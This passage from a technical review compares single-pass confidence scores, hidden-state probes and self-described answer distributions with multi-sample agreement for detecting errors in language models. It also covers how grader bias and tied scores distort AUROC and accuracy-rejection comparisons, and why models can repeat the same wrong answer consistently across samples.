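where p₁ to p_K are the probabilities of those texts, from highest to lowest. This is a lower bound on the entropy over all texts, because no text outside the top K can be more probable than p_K. With K = 1 it reduces to −ln p₁, the same quantity that G-NLL approximates.

For the question about the sixth president, keeping the two Adamses gives 1.84 − 0.48 = 1.36. Nguyen and colleagues report 0.40 instead, because their search returned "John Quincy Adams" three times and the sum includes every copy. Repeated answers lower the uncertainty, so PRO also depends on a kind of agreement.

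Across five models and three question sets, PRO had an average AUROC of 0.739, compared with 0.715 for the probability of the most likely text and 0.618 for semantic entropy. PRO's lead of 0.024 over the most likely text's probability comes mostly from Llama2-13B, which gained 0.118 on TriviaQA and 0.116 on SciQ, a set of science questions. The other four models gained 0.010 on average. PRO also needs about 100 labelled questions to choose its threshold, and the best threshold ranged from 0.05 to 0.90 across the 15 combinations of model and question set.

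The low figure for semantic entropy is weak evidence about how it would perform with ordinary sampling. Nguyen and colleagues computed it from the search results, which are not random draws from the model, so the share of answers in each group doesn't estimate how likely the model is to give an answer from that group. They did sample at random for a different agreement score, which reached 0.695.

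For most of these models, then, generating nine more likely texts added very little to the probability of the first.

### Class labels and stated digits

In theory, one pass should work best for classification, where a model picks a label from a fixed list, because the answers can be single tokens. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) compared confidence scores on four classification tasks. Two covered the sentiment of film reviews, one the topics of questions, and one how well products match a search.

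They found that stated confidences were coarse. On SST-2, a set of 872 film reviews, Qwen3-32B stated only eight different values, and more than half of them were exactly 95%. An operator therefore has very few thresholds to choose from. Rejecting the least confident 23.6% of the labels gave 97.9% accuracy on the rest. To reach 98%, the operator would have had to use the next available threshold, which rejected 39.7%.

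Their remedy uses the probabilities behind the digits. A model that writes "95" may have given the digit 8 a substantial probability in the first position, and the text doesn't show this. They compute the expected value of each digit and add the two:

confidence = Σ 10d × P(first digit is d) + Σ d × P(second digit is d).

Suppose the first digit is 9 with probability 0.7 and 8 with probability 0.3, and the second is 5 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2. The confidence is then 87 + 4 = 91%, even though the model wrote 95%. (The formula treats the digits as independent. An exact calculation would need the second digit's probabilities after every possible first digit, and an ordinary pass gives them only after the digit that the model wrote.)

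On SST-2, the number of different values rose from 8 to 630, and reaching 98% accuracy now required rejecting only 28.1% of the labels. The area under the accuracy-rejection curve, which averages the accuracy of the remaining answers over all rejection rates, rose from 0.713 to 0.736 across the four tasks. Averaging four sampled confidences gave a similar area, 0.734, but took four times the compute.

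The AUROC improved by much less. The table below gives Merdjanovska and colleagues' averages for Qwen3-32B, with cost as a multiple of the tokens needed to predict the label alone:

| Score | AUROC without reasoning | AUROC with reasoning | Cost without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the label | 0.623 | 0.529 | 1.0 |
| Agreement, four samples | 0.573 | 0.622 | 4.0 |
| One stated confidence | 0.661 | 0.659 | 1.7 |
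| One stated confidence, weighted digits | 0.670 | not reported | 1.7 |
| Mean of four stated confidences | 0.678 | 0.688 | 6.8 |

Without reasoning, the label's probability was a better measure of uncertainty than agreement among samples, as the theory predicts. With reasoning, the probability's performance fell almost to chance, and agreement was the better measure. Welch and colleagues found the same reversal for questions about images.

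The weighted digits show that one pass can contain more information about a stated confidence than the text does. Merdjanovska and colleagues drew only four samples, so we can't conclude that one pass matches ten samples. With four samples, agreement can take at most four values, and most labels get the highest one.

### Tied scores and the accuracy-rejection curve

The small number of values also caused a problem in measuring the area under the accuracy-rejection curve. The curve has one point for each threshold an operator could set, and by convention it ends at an accuracy of 1 when the operator rejects everything. To calculate the area, a researcher has to choose how to interpolate between the points.

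If a classifier is right 70% of the time and gives every answer the same confidence, its confidence score is useless because the operator can only accept everything or reject everything. Joining these two points with a straight line gives an area of (0.70 + 1)/2 = 0.85. Stepwise interpolation, which keeps the curve at 0.70 until the next threshold, gives an area of 0.70. The straight line gives a larger area because it includes accuracies that no threshold can achieve.

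Agreement among four samples behaves somewhat like this useless score because so many answers are tied. With straight lines, Merdjanovska and colleagues found that agreement had the largest area of the five existing methods they compared on Qwen3-32B, at 0.808. With steps, its area fell to 0.683, the smallest of the five. The area for label probabilities, which rarely tie, was 0.723 either way. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreement also went from first to last, but among four methods, because Claude's interface didn't provide token probabilities.

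They recommend steps, but they inspected published code and found that several earlier studies used straight lines. AUROC gives tied pairs half credit, so a constant score gets 0.5 and is not inflated in this way. Agreement also ranked last on AUROC when the model answered without reasoning.

### How answer length and graders change the ranking

AUROC has a different weakness because it depends on first deciding which answers are correct. For free text, researchers usually leave this to a program called a grader, whose mistakes can favour one confidence score over another.

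ROUGE-L, a common grader, measures how much an answer's words overlap with those of a reference answer. It combines precision (the share of the answer's words that match) with recall (the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer). If the reference is "Paris", the answer "Paris" scores 1. "The capital of France is Paris" has a recall of 1 but a precision of 1/6, so it scores 0.29, and a grader with a threshold of 0.3 marks it wrong.

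The longer answer will usually have a lower text probability too. Text probability then gets credit for detecting an error that doesn't exist.

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, proved that shared biases of this kind distort AUROC rankings, while random grading errors only add noise and pull every AUROC towards 0.5. They then compared eight kinds of confidence score under seven graders, using four models and four datasets. Counting the words or characters in an answer was competitive with real confidence scores when the grader measured word overlap or the similarity of text embeddings, but came last when a language model did the grading.

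To find out which graders to trust, Santilli and colleagues had four people mark each of 450 answers. Language-model graders agreed most closely with the human marks. These graders can still introduce a shared bias, particularly if the same model both grades the answers and helps compute the confidence score.

In Nguyen and colleagues' results for Gemma-7B on SciQ, changing the grader's ROUGE-L threshold reversed which method did better, with the same model, questions and answers. At a threshold of 0.1, semantic density, a score that compares the meanings of ten answers, had an AUROC of 0.741, compared with 0.726 for text probability. At the stricter threshold of 0.5, semantic density rose only to 0.750, while text probability rose to 0.823.

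G-NLL's results may include some of this effect. On short phrases, its lead over discrete semantic entropy fell from 0.019 when Aichberger and colleagues graded by word overlap to 0.011 when a language model graded the same answers.

Ielanskyi and colleagues measured how much the choice of grader could improve a method's ranking. As a fairer reference, they averaged over several language-model graders. With this average, G-NLL was among the top three methods in 37.5% of the question-answering comparisons, but picking the most favourable grader raised this to 68.8%. For answer length alone, the share rose from 31.2% to 56.2%.

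Length-normalised semantic entropy did better than G-NLL under the fair reference, ranking in the top three 56.2% of the time. This weakens the claim that one pass beats sampling. The result is unlikely to reflect bias against G-NLL, since G-NLL's three inventors co-authored the study.

Even an unbiased grader adds noise. If it flips each mark at random with probability p, Ielanskyi and colleagues show that the measured AUROC becomes

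AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p.

With p = 0.1, true values of 0.82 and 0.79 become 0.756 and 0.732. The order is unchanged, but the gap shrinks by a fifth. In practice, they found that AUROC estimates from a single language-model grader could have a standard deviation of up to 0.04, and that using four graders roughly halved it. The leads of 0.027 for first-token confidence and 0.014 for G-NLL are both smaller than 0.04. Some of this noise moves competing scores up or down together, and averaging over many models and datasets reduces it further, but neither lead is large enough to show that one pass is clearly better.

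Gabriel and Wang checked whether first-token confidence merely reflects answer length. Longer answers had slightly lower confidence, with correlations between −0.11 and −0.25. After controlling for whether the answer was correct, the correlations nearly disappeared on PopQA but stayed at about −0.18 for Llama and Mistral on TriviaQA. A larger Qwen model graded the answers, and two of the three cases where first-token confidence significantly outperformed semantic agreement came from the Qwen model under test. Gabriel and Wang acknowledge this could have introduced a bias.

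### Where one pass can replace ten samples

The case for replacing ten samples with one pass is strongest for short factual answers that a model gives without reasoning. On these, first-token confidence and G-NLL both performed about as well as sampling across eight open models from 7 to 70 billion parameters. The grading problems make it doubtful that token scores are better than sampling, but they only need to roughly match its AUROC to show that generating ten times as much text isn't helping.

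This fits the access explanation, provided that access means seeing the distribution, not necessarily sampling from it. In short answers, most of the uncertainty is about which name or number to give, and the token probabilities show it directly. Where they don't show the uncertainty directly, sampling should regain its advantage. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) makes the usual objection that a model may split its probability among different wordings of one answer. The objection is sound, but the G-NLL results suggest that this splitting matters little when answers are only a few words long.

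For longer outputs, the evidence is mixed. On full-sentence answers, one pass and ten samples performed about equally poorly. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that G-NLL did well on longer pieces of code, where correctness is measured with unit tests and so isn't affected by a grader's bias. They also found that no method was best on every kind of task, so a method's success on trivia is weak evidence of how it will do on other tasks.

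Nobody has shown that token probabilities can replace sampling for answers that follow a reasoning trace, and the results from Merdjanovska and colleagues suggest that they can't. The probabilities of the final tokens reflect only the trace that the model happened to write. The experiments with first-token confidence and G-NLL also didn't include the largest current models. Many of those models are available only through interfaces that don't return token probabilities, so anyone using them has to sample or ask the model how confident it is.

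## What models can report about their answer distribution, and what their hidden states contain

When token probabilities are unavailable or uninformative, there are two other ways to learn about the answer distribution without sampling. Someone running the model can read its hidden states, the vectors that each layer computes for each token. Anyone can ask the model to describe the answers it might give.

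Three claims are easy to confuse here:

- **Representation:** the hidden states differ systematically between questions with one likely answer and questions with many.
- **Extraction:** a trained classifier can use those differences to predict how much the answers to a new question would vary.
- **Self-report:** the model can put its answer distribution into words.

A model could represent its answer distribution in a form that no simple classifier can extract. A classifier could also extract the distribution from a model that can't describe it. In a weak sense, the model always represents the distribution, because its hidden states and parameters together determine it. In practice, it matters most whether a calculation can recover the distribution with much less compute than sampling.

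### Semantic entropy probes

The early evidence for extraction comes from Kossen and colleagues. They used probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's hidden states. A semantic entropy probe predicts from a single hidden state whether ten samples would disagree. Training one takes four steps:

1. Generate a greedy answer to each training question, and save the hidden state at one layer and one token.
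2. Draw ten more answers at temperature 1 and compute their discrete semantic entropy.
3. Label each question as high or low in entropy. The cut-off is the one that leaves the entropies in each group as close as possible to their group's mean, measured by squared distance.
4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from the saved hidden state.

None of these steps requires knowing the right answers, so any collection of questions will do. Once trained, the probe adds almost no compute.

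For short answers from four models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, the probes predicted whether entropy was high or low with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95. This AUROC does not measure how well they predict errors. The probes did only slightly worse when applied to the last token of the question, before the model had generated anything. An operator could therefore redirect a doubtful question before generating an answer.

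A probe can get a high AUROC just by recognising the type of question, though. BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, contains many yes/no questions, which tend to have low entropy because they have so few possible answers. Kossen and colleagues suspect that recognising these questions explains much of their probe's very high AUROC on BioASQ with Llama-2-7B.

They therefore changed the model's uncertainty while keeping the questions the same, by adding a passage containing the answer to each TriviaQA question. This raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy from 26% to 78% and cut its average semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions of high entropy also fell, although its training data included no passages. This is better evidence than AUROC alone, but not conclusive, since a prompt with a passage also looks different from one without.

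### Predicting entropy or predicting correctness

Kossen and colleagues compared their entropy probes with accuracy probes, which use the same kind of classifier but are trained on answers marked right or wrong. When the training and test questions came from the same dataset, the two kinds detected errors about equally well. On datasets not used in training, the entropy probes had a higher AUROC in all six combinations of model and answer length, by 0.022 to 0.105.

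Kossen and colleagues suggest that entropy is easier to read from hidden states than correctness because entropy is a property of the model, whereas correctness also depends on the outside world. An accuracy probe may also learn shortcuts, such as which topics the model tends to get wrong in one dataset, and these may not apply to other datasets.

Still, the entropy probes didn't match semantic entropy computed from ten samples. They captured part of what sampling measures, using about a tenth of the compute.

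### Probes on newer models

*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* repeats the comparison on Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B, Gemma 3 4B and Ministral 8B. Both kinds of probe read the hidden state just before the first answer token. Averaged over the four models, the AUROCs for detecting wrong answers were:

| Questions | Semantic entropy, ten samples | Entropy probe | Accuracy probe | Both probes combined |
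|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.826 | 0.745 | 0.801 | 0.824 |
| BioASQ | 0.760 | 0.723 | 0.721 | 0.732 |
| MedicalQA (medical exam questions) | 0.702 | 0.610 | 0.659 | 0.662 |

The entropy probe still trails real sampling by 0.04 to 0.09, and the gap varies a great deal between models. For Gemma, the probe nearly matched sampling on TriviaQA (0.748 against 0.752) and BioASQ (0.776 against 0.777). For Llama on TriviaQA, it was far behind (0.723 against 0.884), and for Ministral on MedicalQA, it was close to chance (0.539, against 0.772 for sampling). Each test set had only about 150 questions, so the figures for single models are rough.

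Together, the two probes detected errors on TriviaQA as well as ten samples did, before the model had written a word. An operator with a few hundred marked questions can therefore sometimes get the same error detection without the extra samples. The result doesn't show that one hidden state contains the whole answer distribution, because part of the probes' performance came from marked answers, which sampling doesn't need. Each probe was also trained and tested on the same question set, so the experiment doesn't show whether entropy probes keep their advantage on unfamiliar questions.

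Other recent work extracts more than a label of high or low uncertainty. *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (Phillips, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a small student model to predict the whole distribution over answer meanings before the main model generates any answer tokens. The entropy of the predicted distribution was competitive with sampling at predicting errors on TriviaQA and MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. The predicted distribution can also show whether a particular answer is likely, which a single entropy score cannot. *Beyond Tokens* (2026) found that hidden states cluster by the probability of the meaning the model is expressing, and used a probe of that probability to speed up text generation.

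Han, Band and colleagues (2025) tested probes on longer texts and larger models, with up to 405 billion parameters. In *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, they report that a probe on one generated text performed comparably to methods that need many samples, while using up to 100 times fewer arithmetic operations. But these probes predict whether a statement is true, so their success is evidence that hidden states contain signs of error, which may differ from signs of a spread-out distribution.

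### Probes on unfamiliar data

The main doubt about all these probes is whether they work on data unlike their training set. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) found that much of a leading detector's performance on the popular RAGTruth dataset came from a spurious correlation in the data. After controlling for it, the detector did no better than a simple linear probe, and every method analysed was close to random on unfamiliar data. *Hidden Failures in Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) also found that uncertainty probes become less reliable outside their training data, although probes that used middle layers and pooled information from several tokens were more robust.

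A probe can be perfectly accurate without detecting what it was meant to detect. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), probes distinguished deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning with 100% accuracy, but the three kinds of problem also came in different formats, and that difference explained the entire result.

These findings don't directly contradict those of Kossen and colleagues, who also found that accuracy probes get worse on new datasets and proposed entropy as a target that transfers better. But they tested transfer only between sets of fairly short factual questions. The evidence for extraction is good when new questions resemble the training questions, and weak otherwise.

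### Asking a model to describe its possible answers

A model that could state its answer distribution would make probes unnecessary. Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can do this in *Self-reflective Uncertainties*. If a model's sampled answers to a question about the main city of France are mostly Paris, with some Marseille and Toulouse, an ideal reply might give Paris as the probable answer and the other two as less likely.

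Their metric, SelfReflect, measures how well such a summary stands in for real samples:

1. Draw 50 answers from the model as a reference, and another 50 for testing.
2. Hide one word in a test answer.
3. Have a second model, the judge, predict the hidden word twice, once after reading the summary and once after reading the 50 reference answers.
4. Measure the distance between the judge's two sets of word probabilities, and average it over words, answers and questions.

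Suppose 35 of the 50 reference answers name Paris and the rest name Marseille. After reading them, the judge might give "Paris" a probability of about 0.7 in "The main city is ___". A summary that mentions only Paris would raise this probability to nearly 1, while one that gives the right odds would leave it near 0.7. A lower score therefore means a more faithful summary.

The metric can detect fairly subtle faults. It rated a complete summary above one that left out some possibilities 94.2% of the time, while a language model asked to rate the summaries directly did so 47.9% of the time. The metric also agreed with the majority of human raters nearly as well as the raters agreed with each other.

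Kirchhof and colleagues then compared a plain greedy answer, a description of the possible answers written in one pass, and a summary of ten real samples written by the same model. They used 1,000 questions from each of TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA. Some of the scores, multiplied by 1,000, were:

| Model | Greedy answer | Description in one pass | Summary of ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
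| Qwen2.5-72B | 91 | 94 | 85 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 89 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 97 |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 93 | 96 | 86 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 96 | 108 | 91 |

The one-pass description beat the greedy answer by a point or more for only two of the 20 models, both small, and by a single point each time. The summary of ten samples beat the greedy answer by at least a point for 18 of the 20. The models could therefore write a good summary once they had the samples, but they couldn't produce the right contents without sampling.

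A greedy answer is a strong baseline because Qwen2.5-72B always gave the same answer to about half of the questions, and for those a plain answer is the ideal summary. The scores have no natural scale, but on one set of questions, people who summarised the model's samples by hand scored 90, and the model's own summaries of samples scored 88. There was probably little room for improvement.

The two methods did not use equal compute. For the reasoning models, a one-pass description took 3.6 seconds on average and a summary of ten samples took 7.0. But a lack of compute doesn't seem to have limited the single pass. Kirchhof and colleagues prompted the 16 non-reasoning models to think through the possible answers before describing them. This took about 50% longer than a direct description, and gave a worse score for 11 models and a better one for only three.

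The descriptions went wrong mainly by including too many answers. For 36% of questions, Qwen2.5-72B's reasoned summary listed several answers although its samples all agreed. The samples agreed on about 54% of questions, so the summary listed several answers for roughly two thirds of those.

### Faithful descriptions and useful ones

These results seem to conflict with Podolak and Verma's finding that longer reasoning made the same DeepSeek model's stated confidence much better at detecting errors, but the two experiments measure success differently. SelfReflect measures how well a description matches the model's own samples, while AUROC measures how well a confidence score separates correct answers from wrong ones.

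Reasoning can help detect errors without reproducing the sampled answer distribution. Suppose a model names the same wrong city in all ten samples, but lists two other cities when it reasons about the question and therefore states a confidence of 50%. That confidence helps an operator find the error, but it misdescribes the answer distribution, because the model would almost never answer with either of the other cities.

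The invented alternatives are sometimes right, too. On Natural Questions, a language-model judge found the correct answer in 71.3% of greedy answers, 74.1% of reasoned summaries and 76.0% of summaries of samples. (A text that mentions more answers has more chances to include the right one.)

Some of DeepSeek's poor score may also have a simpler cause. It gave its greedy answers without reasoning but its descriptions after reasoning, which can change the answer distribution. The model could therefore have been describing the answers it would give after reasoning, which may differ from those it gives without reasoning.

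### Asking for a probability for every candidate

*Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, by Wang and colleagues, provides the best evidence for self-report. When a model listed the plausible answers with a probability for each, those probabilities detected errors better than a single stated confidence on most tasks, though not on competition maths.

The benefit comes partly from making the probabilities add up to 1. When Wang and colleagues dropped that requirement, GPT-4.1's AUROC on multiple-choice questions fell from 0.760 to 0.680, and rescaling the probabilities afterwards with a program brought it back to 0.750. On open questions, however, dropping the requirement raised the AUROC from 0.718 to 0.733, and rescaling lowered it to 0.674. A program can safely rescale the probabilities when the list of options is complete, but on open questions the model has to estimate how much probability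 to leave for answers it hasn't listed.

Wang and colleagues also trained models with reinforcement learning, using the reward

r = y − (c − y)²,

where c is the stated confidence in the chosen answer, and y is 1 if that answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. An output whose probabilities don't add up to 1 gets a reward of −1 instead. The results for Qwen3-4B were:

| What the model states | AUROC, multiple choice | AUROC, open questions | Calibration error, multiple choice | Calibration error, open questions |
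|---|---|---|---|---|
| One confidence, prompted | 0.658 | 0.645 | 0.425 | 0.630 |
| Full distribution, prompted | 0.670 | 0.681 | 0.202 | 0.331 |
| One confidence, trained | 0.624 | 0.742 | 0.318 | 0.254 |
| Full distribution, trained | 0.705 | 0.748 | 0.180 | 0.093 |

Training improved the full distribution on all four measures. On open questions, it also brought the AUROC of a single confidence nearly level with that of the full distribution, so a model can learn much of the longer format's advantage there without using that format. The calibration errors of the two formats still differed clearly.

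Whether the model learns to report its answer distribution is another matter. If an answer has a probability q of being correct, the expected reward is

q − q(1 − c)² − (1 − q)c²,

which is highest when c = q. The reward therefore favours the chance of being correct, whatever share of samples would contain the answer. For a wrong answer that the model gives every time, the ideal confidence under this reward is 0, while a faithful report of the answer distribution would give it 1. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy, AUROC and calibration, all of which depend on the truth, so their results are compatible with those of Kirchhof and colleagues.

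Wang and colleagues reported a nearly sixfold reduction in compute, but they got it by combining several sampled traces, so it doesn't show that one pass can replace sampling either.

### Judging an answer with other samples in view

If a model had full access to its answer distribution, showing it a few of its own samples should give it no new information. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, with models of up to 52 billion parameters. They showed a model one of its answers, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "True" as a confidence score called P(True).

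In another version, the prompt first listed five of the model's own samples, introduced as brainstormed ideas. In the paper's example, the question is who was the third president of the United States, and the ideas are James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson again and George Washington. The model then has to judge whether James Monroe is correct.

Seeing the samples significantly improved the model's judgement on all the short-answer tasks, which included trivia and arithmetic. It helped less with code and worked solutions to maths problems, perhaps because long answers are harder to compare.

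This supports the access explanation, since the samples gave the model information it hadn't used when it saw only one answer. It doesn't show that the model counted how often each answer appeared, because seeing the name "Thomas Jefferson" even once might help it recognise the right answer. The method also takes extra compute, because the model has to generate five answers and then read them.

Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, from the question alone, their probability of answering it correctly, called P(IK) for "I know". The training target for each question was the share of 30 sampled answers that were correct, so the model learned to estimate that share without sampling. After training on TriviaQA, the 52-billion-parameter model's predictions were very well calibrated on new TriviaQA questions. On other tasks they were often badly calibrated and usually too low,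 although larger models generalised better.

Unlike Kossen and colleagues, Kadavath and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model along with the part that outputs P(IK). Their result therefore shows that a model can learn to predict its own success, but not that its hidden states contained this prediction before fine-tuning.

### Whether stated confidence reports correctness or commitment

Kumaran proposes in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* that a model's stated confidence reflects its readiness to stand by its answer. This could explain any mismatch between the model's stated confidence and its answer distribution.

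In the experiment, a model first answers a question and states its confidence. Later it sees its answer again and decides whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". The confidence score can then predict two things, whether the answer was correct and whether the model stood by it. Kumaran calls the difference between the two AUROCs the decision–truth gap:

gap = AUROC for the decision − AUROC for correctness.

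Four models answered multiple-choice questions without reasoning. Each answer was a single letter, so the token probabilities were the answer distribution and could be compared directly with the model's stated confidence. Token probabilities predicted correctness with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence. The average gap was close to zero for token probabilities and 0.16 for stated confidence, though the 0.16 is an average over all the experiments, including those on four reasoning models.

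A positive gap doesn't prove much by itself. A perfectly calibrated model might state 60% confidence for half its answers and 80% for the rest, and abstain whenever its confidence is below 70%. Its confidence would predict whether it abstains with an AUROC of 1, but whether it is correct with an AUROC of only 0.62. The gap would be 0.38, even though the stated confidence is only a calibrated estimate of correctness.

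Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that the token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but it predicted correctness no better than chance, with a median of 0.49. Removing the part of the token probabilities that stated confidence could account for left an AUROC of 0.63 for the decision and 0.69 for correctness. So for these models, stated confidence added hardly any information about correctness to what the answer distribution contained, but it did add information about the decision.

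The hidden states of Gemma 4 31B also predicted whether the model would abstain better than whether its answer was correct. A probe applied just after the model had answered, before it was told it could abstain, predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.94. A probe for correctness reached only 0.66, about the same as the model's stated confidences and token probabilities combined.

Before the model answered, the correctness probe scored 0.53, almost at chance, while the pre-answer accuracy probes on TriviaQA averaged 0.80. This may be because Kumaran's questions came from SimpleQA, which is deliberately hard, while TriviaQA mixes easy and hard questions. If so, pre-answer probes may mostly be detecting how difficult the question is.

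Steering experiments, which add a chosen vector to the hidden states, suggest that models use both signals. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*) changed how often a model abstained by steering it along a direction derived from token probabilities. Kumaran later got a similar effect by steering along the part of the stated-confidence direction that is independent of token probabilities.

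The case is weaker for reasoning models, whose stated confidence may still be mainly an estimate of correctness. The gap was positive in 15 of 16 combinations of model and question set, but the final token's probability is a poor measure of the answer distribution after reasoning, so controlling for it removes very little of the distribution's influence. Kumaran also controlled for whether each answer was correct, and stated confidence kept most of its power to predict the decision. The perfectly calibrated model in the example would pass that test too, because it states 60% for some of its correct answers and 80% for others. Stated confidence was also the better predictor of correctness in four of the seven combinations where Kumaran could compare it with token probabilities.

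## Errors that repeated sampling misses, and disagreement that is not error

A score can describe a model's answer distribution perfectly and still miss an error if the model gives the same wrong answer every time. It can also wrongly indicate an error when the answers differ but are all acceptable.

### Self-consistent errors

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, define a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that a model repeats in every sample. They compare the greedy answer with 15 samples drawn at a temperature of 0.5, and count an error as self-consistent if all 16 answers mean the same thing. They call every other error inconsistent.

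They counted self-consistent and inconsistent errors for nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on TriviaQA and SciQ. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about the same number of self-consistent errors or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' errors.

To see how well existing scores detect each kind, Tan and colleagues built pairs of test sets with the same numbers of right and wrong answers. The wrong answers were all self-consistent in one set and all inconsistent in the other. Averaged over four models and both question sets, the AUROCs were:

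| Score | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Average token log-probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True), the model's own judgement | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Probe, trained on the other question set | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Probe, trained on the same question set | 0.91 | 0.81 |

The poor result for semantic entropy follows almost directly from the definition. Self-consistent errors have an entropy of about 0. If a share s of the correct answers also has an entropy of 0, those pairs tie and count as half right, while all the other pairs are in the wrong order. The AUROC is then s/2, which can't exceed 0.5. (Measured entropies aren't always exactly 0, so two of the eight results came out slightly above 0.5.)

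The results for P(True) and the probes are more informative, because the definition doesn't determine them. Both scores got worse on self-consistent errors but still did better than chance, so on these errors a single pass contains some information about correctness that ten samples lack. The probes had the advantage of training on answers already marked right or wrong.

Drawing more samples would hardly make self-consistent errors easier to detect. If a model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.95, all 15 of 15 samples will have that answer 46% of the time. With 1,000 samples, about 50 would have a different answer, but the same would be true if the model gave a correct answer with probability 0.95.

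### High agreement on hard questions

Agreement can also mislead when it falls short of 100%. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 people on a graduate course had collected from three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They drew 50 samples per question from AIME and GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions with four options each. Higher agreement went with higher accuracy in all 12 combinations of model, prompt and question set, but the rank correlations were only 0.20 to 0.59. On GPQA, the results included:

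| Model | Average agreement | Majority answer correct | Questions with agreement of 0.8 or more | Wrong among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.76 | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.82 | 52% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, step-by-step prompt | 0.79 | 58% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.89 | 48% | 77% | 48% |

The largest model's repeated samples agreed most often, but its answers were slightly less accurate than the mini version's. Nearly half of its high-agreement answers were wrong.

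Some of this agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's majority accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, and its majority answer had the same content in every order for only 35% of the questions. The confidence intervals for accuracy overlap, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Fifty samples from one prompt all share the same option order, so they can agree because of it. Sampling with different orders would show whether the answer depends on the order.

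The data have other weaknesses. The participants wrote their own prompts and didn't record which versions of the models they used, and a few GPQA questions seem to have wrong answer keys. Ding repeated the comparison with known versions on 48 questions. GPT-4.1 again had higher agreement than the mini version (0.89 against 0.82), though both were 48% accurate. The 48% error rate comes from one non-reasoning model on one very hard test, so it is weak evidence about easier questions.

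Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, found that majority voting can lower the chance of a correct answer when a model's samples tend to agree on a wrong one. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time. One sample has a 30% chance of being right, but the majority of 64 samples is right only about 3% of the time. On GPQA Diamond, voting over 64 samples lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the gains on other questions outweighed these losses.

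Agreement was a weak guide to which majority answers to trust. With Qwen, 52.5% were right when agreement was at least 0.75, compared with 33.9% when it was below 0.5. With Llama, the figures were 28.6% and 30.4%. (Llama's accuracy on a single sample was barely above the 25% expected from guessing, so there wasn't much for any score to detect.)

Token probabilities didn't help to choose between samples either. Even when one of Qwen's samples disagreed with the majority, the odds favoring its chosen letter over the next-best letter were typically more than 700 million to one. Among samples for the same question, confidence was no higher for right answers than for wrong ones. We would expect this from the formula for reasoning traces, though Bahuguna reports the result for only one model.

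Bahuguna at first blamed the failures of both agreement and token entropy on confidence that doesn't track correctness, then withdrew that explanation and left the failure of agreement as an open problem. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) partly answer it in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*. They estimated each question's answer distribution from some batches of samples, simulated independent draws from it, and compared the simulated agreement with the real agreement in other batches where the majority was wrong.

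For five open models on GPQA and AIME, a simulation of independent draws reproduced all of the agreement, as expected, because separate samples from one prompt should be independent draws from one distribution. For Ding's GPT-4.1 data, the simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME. The shortfall may well come from the participants' different prompts, which would have given each batch a somewhat different answer distribution.

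When the open models' samples agree on a wrong answer, their agreement correctly measures an answer distribution that favours that answer. There is no sign that faulty sampling causes the agreement. The simulation can't show why the distribution favours that answer.

### Reasoning makes wrong answers more alike

Reasoning could make a model's wrong answers more varied or more alike. Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one can't show which, because the two usually differ in training as well. Althoubi avoided this problem by using Qwen3, which can run with reasoning on or off using the same weights.

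Althoubi tested Qwen3 at 8 and 32 billion parameters, each with reasoning on and off, along with two Olmo-3 models that reason and two Gemma-3 models that don't. Each of these eight setups answered 1,171 problems eight times, for a total of 74,944 answers. The problems came from GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro and three maths datasets (MATH-500, AIME and AMC).

The main measurement is the collision index, which is the chance that two wrong answers drawn at random from the samples for one problem are the same:

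collision index = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / n(n − 1),

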